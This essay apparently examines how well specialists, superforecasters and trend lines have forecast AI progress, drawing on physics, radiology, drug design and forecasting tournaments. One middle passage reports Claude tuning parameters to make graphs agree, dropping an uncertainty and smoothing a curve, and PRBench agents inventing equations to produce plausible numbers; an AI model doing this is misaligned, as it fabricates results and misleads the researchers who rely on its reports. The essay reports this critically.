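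More than two years earlier, in the month DM21 was announced, Lowe (2021) warned in *AI Improvements in Chemical Calculations* that its better accuracy probably would not extend to transition metals. Derek Lowe is a drug-discovery chemist who has been checking claims about his industry on his blog since 2002. He was right to expect trouble with transition metals but slightly wrong about its nature, since the accuracy mostly did extend and the difficulty was getting DM21 to produce an answer. He said plainly that he was not a computational chemist, but he didn't need to be, because he was asking what DM21 had been trained to do and where people were about to apply it.

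Lowe also called DM21 an impressive advance and thought similar methods might fix other weaknesses of DFT, given enough reliable data. A colleague of titotal's who works on functionals was much more doubtful. He thought a learned functional would be too jagged for a program to find the lowest energy reliably, and that the best hope was to learn only a few parameters of existing formulas. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers released Skala, a functional learned from a far larger set of accurate calculations. Its error on a standard test of small molecules was about one kilocalorie per mole. That favours Lowe's view, although Skala's first version was for lighter elements and so did not solve the problem of transition metals.

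### Titotal's forecast for the next decade

Titotal wrote the essay in early 2025. (It refers to the 2024 critique of A-Lab as last year's, and ChatGPT still made images with DALL-E 3, which OpenAI replaced that March.) Many of the essay's findings about language models were fair then but are now out of date. Titotal took two minutes to place an extra atom in a crystal by hand and seven to get a chatbot to do it. Chatbots invented settings for less popular simulation programs, and AI agents that could run programs themselves were "still fairly untested".

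When someone at the conference asked the three professors whether AI would take their jobs, none saw any chance of it in the foreseeable future. Titotal agreed, forecasting that for the next decade, and probably longer, AI would not replace researchers in the field or massively speed up the hard parts of their work, but would remain a tool for the rote and tedious parts.

The forecast runs until about 2035, so it is too early to judge, but one of the reasons behind it has already proved wrong. Titotal thought AI companies were running out of easily collected data and hitting diminishing returns, but the results in mathematics alone show that progress didn't slow. In an earlier forum post, written partly "for future vindication", titotal had likewise predicted that language models would disappoint because progress seemed to be slowing.

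Another reason concerns adoption rather than AI's abilities. Titotal gives the example of AiiDA, a tool that runs tens of thousands of processes an hour on different programs and computers. It has been free since 2020, but only a handful of the posters had used it. Most researchers, including titotal, don't have the computing budget for that many simulations, so automating them saves little time. This is a good argument, and it would apply just as well to a flawless AI agent that did the same job. It applies much less to an agent that can choose which simulation to run and detect nonsensical results, the part of the job titotal considers most valuable.

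Evidence from 2026 suggests that materials science still has this kind of bottleneck. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the field, concludes that autonomous discovery now has powerful enough models but lacks a system that connects their separate abilities to better laboratory results. Proteins were easier because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. A material's properties also depend on how it was heated, cooled and processed, and results from one laboratory may not hold in another with a dirtier vacuum chamber. Materials science has no public collection of such measurements comparable to the protein data that AlphaFold learned from. Latent.Space's *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"* (2026), an interview with the chemical engineer Heather Kulik, reports her view that the field still needs curious people working on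 questions that have no obvious commercial payoff.

Titotal also thought AI couldn't transform the field without signs of it appearing at a conference first. That is probably true, but the signs could appear only shortly before the transformation. In mathematics, the share of new papers with an AI contribution rose tenfold between March and August 2026. Someone who surveyed an annual mathematics conference that March would have found almost no sign of AI, and by the next conference AI would have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

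### Two weeks instead of a year

Theoretical physicists don't have to wait for laboratory experiments, but they have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for most of their results. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Harvard professor Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a full research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. The goal was to fix a prediction about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of this debris with a number called the C-parameter, and at one value of it the usual approximations give nonsensical results.

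He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude written instructions, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. With help from two other models, Claude divided the work into 102 tasks, and after three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional.

When Schwartz read the paper closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs agree. On one graph, it had dropped a source of uncertainty as too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to confirm that error, though he could tell Claude what to fix in a couple of sentences. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work, and in a few places all three models missed the same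 terms. The paper went through more than 110 drafts.

Schwartz says the project took two weeks with AI. He estimates that it would have taken one to two years with a student he supervised, or three to five months working alone without AI, which makes AI six to eleven times faster than working alone. These are his own estimates for one project, chosen because it suited the test, and he published them on Anthropic's website. Even so, a physicist who had asked for the paper in one prompt and stopped there would have reported that AI couldn't do this work, and a non-physicist would have accepted the false draft on day three.

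The same weaknesses appeared in a systematic test, PRBench, a Peking University benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the numerical results of published physics papers. No agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. The best one, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, scored 34% on a measure that also gave credit for understanding the paper and writing parts of the code correctly. The agents got signs wrong and replaced difficult models with textbook versions. When a result looked wrong, some of them made up an equation that gave a plausible number, much as Claude had done with Schwartz.

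PRBench and Schwartz describe the same faults in the models of early 2026, though it would be easy to cite PRBench as evidence that AI is bad at physics and Schwartz as evidence of the opposite. The difference is that Schwartz was there to catch the mistakes. Titotal's forecast that AI would need an expert present was right about these models, but the work still went about ten times faster. If that holds up in other projects, titotal was right that AI could not work alone but wrong that this would keep it to the tedious parts.

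Schwartz also forecast, "by blunt extrapolation", that models would reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc by March 2027. He thought they had reached the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025 and of a second-year student by December, and said this project would have been impossible three months earlier. Two points are a weak basis for predicting a date, particularly when one person has judged both. But he at least used a rate of change, unlike most people who forecast from a spot check.

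The results since then fit his forecast reasonably well. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a general formula for a class of collisions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, after physicists had worked out small cases by hand (Anthropic, 2026). A scaffolded version of the model then proved the formula in about 12 hours. The Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi later used Claude to solve a problem they had been unable to solve for ten years, according to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*. These are selected successes, though, and in both cases physicists had chosen the problem. Schwartz thinks models most lack taste, the sense of which problems are worth trying.

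### The nine-loop challenge

Unlike most sceptics, Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist and now a science writer, named his test in advance. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 7 August 2026), he noted that scholars tend to doubt AI until it reaches their own field, and said he was willing to risk doing the same. He said he would really start to worry when AI solved one of the big problems in scattering amplitudes, the formulas that predict how particles collide.

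One of von Hippel's examples was a six-particle amplitude in a simplified theory of particle physics, calculated to nine "loops". Each extra loop makes the answer more precise, but the work grows exponentially or faster. Physicists already knew a method that should work in principle, but von Hippel thought they lacked the computing power to use it, so an AI system would have to find a way around that limit. He considered this a better test of how frightening AI is than whether its ideas are new.

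Staff at Anthropic read the post, and within about a month Claude had done the nine-loop calculation for roughly $1,000. Von Hippel's follow-up on 4gravitons, *It Got to My Field*, explains that the calculation had not needed so much computing power after all. At least 90% of the computing bill was for running Claude rather than for the physics calculation itself. Around the same time, another group had got most of the way there with much less help from AI. Von Hippel concluded that the result showed a lot about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare could now do, but little about whether AI could make field-defining breakthroughs.

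This is partly fair, though it may look like changing the standard after the result. Von Hippel wanted to see AI get past a computing limit, and the limit turned out not to exist. Anthropic had also picked the problem from his list, and its answer happened to be particularly easy to verify. (Anthropic paid him to write about the result on its blog, and he had not seen Claude's logs, though he points out that scientists can try the same public model on similar problems.) The episode does give reason to doubt that specialists can say which problems will be hard for AI. Von Hippel knew this field well and had chosen the problem for his list himself, but he still misjudged why nobody had solved it.

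He didn't think Claude could have done the calculation six months earlier, and he wrote that anyone who expects AI to stop improving needs to argue for that view.

Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded Anthropic, forecast that AI would write papers as good as the top physicists'. Von Hippel replied with a post called *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a claim that could also be made about replacing radiologists.

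### Radiologists

In autumn 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. Two doctors, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists.

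Radiologists mostly disagreed. In the best-known reply, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University said that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't.

The radiologists were right about employment. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that average pay had risen by 48% in a decade, to $520,000. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

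His forecast about ability did better, at least for some kinds of scan. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 80,000 women, radiologists who worked with an AI system had 44% fewer scans to read than the usual pairs of radiologists and found at least as many cancers. General-purpose models were much weaker. In September 2025, researchers gave several of them 50 difficult cases, and the best, GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 83% for radiologists and 45% for trainees. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees but still below the radiologists. As reassurance for trainees, the September result was therefore partly out of date within two months, and today's models are a year newer.

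Adoption was somewhere in between. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI medical devices that American regulators have cleared, and about half of the European radiologists who answered a 2024 survey said they were using AI. Radiologists did not lose their jobs as a result, partly because demand for scans keeps growing and partly because they do more than read images. A study in Vancouver found that reading images took up little more than a third of their time. They also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and supervise scans.

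Hinton drew a conclusion about a profession from a forecast about image reading. He knew far more than the radiologists about how quickly image recognition would improve, but far less about hospitals. Langlotz's reply was very hard to refute because it had no date and would fit almost any level of AI ability. It isn't clear that even the second half of it has come true, since there are so many vacancies that radiologists who avoid AI have had little trouble finding work.

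### Finding drugs and getting them to patients

Drug discovery shows the same gap between what AI can do and the effect it has, but the effect takes much longer to measure. Lowe has argued for years that the industry's worst problem is the failure rate in human trials, rather than the difficulty of finding molecules. Roughly 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they don't work well enough or turn out to be unsafe. Designing molecules faster won't prevent these failures if the industry has misunderstood the disease.

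AI has become very good at the design step. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and that two outside companies made and tested them. The designs worked for 14 of the 15, and for four or more targets they attached at least as strongly as the best published proteins. Anthropic ran the campaign itself, but the outside tests and the stated number of targets make this stronger evidence than most announcements. The laboratory work still took weeks. A protein that attaches to its target is also only the start of a drug, which has to reach the right part of the body, do something useful there and not harm the patient.

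A large advance in AI's abilities can make little difference to drug development. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. If AI instead helped companies choose better targets, so that 80% of drugs failed in trials instead of 90%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. A chemist who doubts that faster design will transform medicine can therefore be right even if AI designs every molecule perfectly. But the chemist's reasoning would not apply to an AI system that was good at predicting which drugs will fail.

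## Do specialists forecast AI better than trained forecasters or trend lines?

Drug chemists, radiologists and number theorists have made forecasts about AI, but mostly about different events, so we can't tell from their records who forecasts best. In a fair comparison, several groups answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers have run a handful of these comparisons since 2016, several with superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. In two of the comparisons, both about biology, the specialists erred in opposite directions.

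### Virologists, AI and novices

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments on viruses. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

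The experts thought this threshold was important. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By their own reasoning, 0.3% was too low, because it assumed that such AI was probably years away. The generalists were no better at predicting when AI would reach the threshold.

Later in 2025, FRI asked a similar mix of people to predict the results of a laboratory trial. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very little instruction. The three main tasks were to grow human cells and keep them alive over several generations, to assemble DNA pieces into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and to produce a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. Everyone could use the internet, and Active Site randomly chose some participants to also have AI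 models from that summer, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
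| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists overestimated the AI group's success by about 35 percentage points, mostly because they overestimated novices who had only the internet by 23 points. They expected AI to add another 10 points and the superforecasters expected it to add eight, but it made no measurable difference. Subtracting one median from another is rough, but the gap is large. The virologists were therefore about as wrong as the superforecasters about the effect of AI, but much worse at predicting how beginners would do. Perhaps people who have done cell culture for twenty years forget how long it took them to learn, though nobody tested that explanation.

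The study included only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The ranking of individual forecasters is a better sign that the virologists were less accurate. Parry and colleagues scored all 77 forecasters on 12 questions, and the top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If those 15 had been chosen at random, the chance of getting no virologists would have been about 1.5%.

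The trial was small too. Its percentages correspond to roughly five successes without AI and four with it, so the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is slightly above that range, while the virologists' 40% is far above it.

AI could match the best virologists on a test and still do little for beginners in the laboratory, because answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI performed at or above expert level on biology tasks that could be done on a computer. Anyone who expected o3's test score to carry over to the laboratory would have overestimated the result of the trial. Some of the forecasters may have done this, since the second survey came after the o3 result.

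After learning the outcome, the forecasters sharply lowered their expectations. Their median forecast was that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Both figures are very close to the original result, even though the AI models in a repeat would be much stronger.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI comes from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts in fields relevant to existential risk. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

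Specialists and trained forecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
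| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave every outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But they were experts on AI and its risks, not mathematicians who set Olympiad problems or the doctors and lawyers whose exams appear in MMLU. Their lead supports asking AI researchers about AI, but it doesn't show how well a specialist in one of the tested fields would have done.

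The lead also comes from four outcomes that were nearly a single event. Language models improved much faster between 2022 and 2025 than most people expected, and a forecaster who did not foresee that would have gotten all four outcomes wrong.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

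Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the formulas are very good at forecasting those. But assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark, so the result is weak evidence on whether trend lines beat people at forecasting AI in particular.

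Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters, although even the median did not clearly beat the trend line. A published spot check comes from one person, so it lacks the benefit of combining forecasts, which was the most reliable improvement in the tournament.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and solar panels

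The tournament's climate questions complicate the AI experts' success, because the experts on those questions overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the relevant experts forecast $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

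In both AI and climate technology, the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters. They were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more of it, which would explain both results even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

Energy experts have not always erred in that direction. Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' past forecasts of energy technology costs, and those of simple models that extend historical trends, against actual costs in 2019. Nearly all the methods underestimated how far costs would fall, with solar panels the best-known case. The experts' worst fault was overconfidence. They set their ranges too narrow, so these contained the true cost much less often than the models' ranges did.

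Whether experts underestimate or overestimate progress depends on the technology. Solar panels and hydrogen are evidence against the rule of thumb, which some people have drawn from AI, that experts always underestimate technology. Trend lines do better when there is a long, steady record to extend, as there was for solar panels. The records for green hydrogen and carbon capture were much shorter.

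### The same questions six years apart

AI researchers have the longest record of forecasts about AI. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that their forecasts looked superb in early 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the researchers had predicted the history essay for 2023.

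Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with a mostly new group. This time, all nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached arrived early, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT reached five about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. Some milestones had been reached before the survey began. For example, a program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

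Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, regardless of the survey date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates would have stayed the same if people had kept the same dates in mind, and moved six years later if they had kept the same number of years in mind. The median moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "about seven years" happened to be right for essays in 2016 but was wrong in 2022.

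The effect of question wording supports his suspicion. In 2016, the researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead about automating every occupation, which ought to mean much the same, the median was 2138. In a 2023 survey, the median answer to the first question was 2047, 13 years earlier than it had been a year before (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

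One of the 32 milestones was proving new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. The researchers expected this in 2066 when asked in 2016, and in 2037 when asked in 2022. If the unit distance result of May 2026 counts, their forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late. Daniel Litt's 3:1 bet looks respectable by comparison, but he made it in 2025, when he had seen much more of what AI could do than they had.

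They also overestimated progress on some tasks. The 2016 group was 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it had not. The most likely reason is that no leading laboratory tried, and whether a forecast of AI's abilities comes true often depends on whether anyone works on the task.

### The expert panel and the Millennium problems

In 2025, FRI began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September of that year, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The respondents included 58 superforecasters and 277 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics or policy research (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). None of these expert groups consisted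 of mathematicians.

For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. AI had produced solutions to two of the problems by the end of November 2026.

That looks like a clear miss, but the question has not formally been settled, and its rules gave people a reason to forecast low. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years from publication, so a proof published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written an unfinished draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. If it holds up, the specialists might hesitate over that last condition. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that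 its prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia.

So a panellist could have thought a proof quite likely and still have answered 20%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He had found the two-year rule, and he gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 (twice the median) and 80% for 2040.

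Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. If the answer for 2030 turns out to be yes, a forecast of 20% would score 0.64, Mayland's forecast would score 0.36, and an uninformed guess of 50% would score 0.25.

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Early in 2025, Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant the one about fluid flow. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or salesmanship. OpenAI solved that problem about 20 months after the remark, before DeepMind did. In this case, discounting everything AI companies say would have made a forecast worse.

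Metaculus forecasters were about as doubtful as the panel, but on a stricter question, which requires an AI system to solve a Millennium problem independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 and about a 26% chance of success before 2030, based on only 17 forecasters.

In late 2025 the panel's experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the section had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems in total.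 The forecast was too low, but one model's results on 15 problems are weak evidence that it was off by five years.

In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, this time defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

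A trend line would have given a higher forecast here. METR's 2025 comparison had found doubling times of two to six months for software and similar fields. If the April figure of 1.5 hours doubled every six months, the slow end of that range, it would reach about four hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would pass six hours. Those doubling times came from tasks that models complete half the time, so the match is not exact. The panel may have been allowing for a slowdown, but there was little sign of one with seven months to go.

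The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but less sceptical on this later question. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Having been wrong about AI before seems to have shifted the superforecasters' forecasts more than the experts'.

### Forecasts for a single year

People have forecast AI better over shorter periods. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the field closely, and half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

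| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
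| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and some of them argued that scores tend to rise quickly to the maximum once they start to climb. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that many people discussed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend.

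Extending the trend did not help forecast revenue. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise, but the novice laboratory trial is evidence against this. The forecasting error is probably smaller than it looks, because a company's decision about its own safety threshold is a poor measure of how much AI helps novices compared with observing them in a laboratory.

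### The programmers who felt faster

As in the novice trial, experts expected too much of AI in a trial METR published in 2025. The trial followed 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and AI researchers 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

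The specialists' forecasts were wrong here, but closer than those of either group of outsiders. After weeks of using AI on their own projects, the programmers still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so they had misjudged whether it helped at all. That mistake is more worrying for spot checks than the forecasting error, because a specialist who tries a model for an afternoon has much less evidence of how useful it is.

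METR ran a follow-up trial with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that programmers from the original group now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought both probably understated the time saved, because many programmers would no longer submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. A forecast based on the first trial that AI would keep slowing experts down would have been wrong within a year, but the economists' forecast of 39% was still too high for the tasks METR could measure.

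### Why knowing a field isn't the same as predicting it

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). He spent the next two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living.

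Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that experts' forecasts were only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas that continued past trends. Specialists did no better in their own areas than well-informed people from other areas. The worst forecasts were long-range ones made in their own speciality by people who explained everything with one big idea. Their knowledge seems to have given them more arguments for what they already believed.

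Part of the explanation is that people improve when they find out quickly and often that they were wrong, and few specialists get that kind of practice at forecasting. A mathematician who misjudges a proof usually finds out because a colleague points to the mistake. But a mathematician who says that AI is decades from proving a particular result may wait decades to be corrected, and by then the forecast may have been forgotten.

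Forecasting also has techniques of its own, and Mayland's account shows several of them. The panel asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars in 2027. He checked how the question defined its terms and looked up the starting point, 0.27% at the end of 2024. Growth had been roughly doubling each year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Then he imagined that he had turned out to be wrong and asked himself why. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, and he suspects that they paid too little attention to factories and regulators. None of this requires knowing how a self-driving car works. (It is too early to say who is right.)

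Tetlock and his colleagues later ran forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Superforecasters' advantage over specialists is less certain than their reputation suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, traces the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% to a comparison that also used different methods to combine each group's forecasts. The better method accounts for part of the gap. The review found few studies that compare experts with generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about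 equally well. Experts and superforecasters also did about equally well in the 2022 tournament.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over to the long run?

Most people who cite an expert on AI want to know about the next ten or twenty years, but nearly all scored forecasts cover three years or less. Those scores would be more useful for judging long-range forecasts if people who were right about 2025 were also likely to be right about 2040.

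In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no connection between how accurate people had been on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be. The most accurate quarter had no distinctive view. Short-run accuracy may still be useful for judging long-run forecasts, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. But siding with the best short-run forecasters can't settle the argument, because they disagree with each other.

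The survey for 2025 had a similar result. People who expected AI to outdo human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups predicted the year's results about equally well.

The surveys of AI researchers are more discouraging. By early 2023, after six years of fairly steady progress, the 2016 survey had a better record than almost any other set of AI forecasts. Anyone who therefore trusted the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to the same kind of people, would have been badly misled when progress sped up.

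Tetlock has also checked some much longer forecasts, in which people estimated in 1988 and 1997 the chances of various political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where expertise gave no advantage. Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces they can follow, while borders often change suddenly. If so, specialists' forecasts of AI would be most useful where progress is slow and visible to them, as with hospital purchasing or drug trials, and least useful where a company can release a much stronger model without warning.

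A forecasting score that arrives after 25 years is little help to people who have to make decisions about AI now. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name slow feedback and the lack of good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes as basic obstacles to forecasting the largest risks. Sarma and colleagues likewise list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of research on when human-level AI will arrive.

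AI systems have become good forecasters, but they don't remove this obstacle. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on a constantly updated set of questions. A system can join the main ranking 50 days after submission, so the ranking mostly rewards accuracy over weeks and months.
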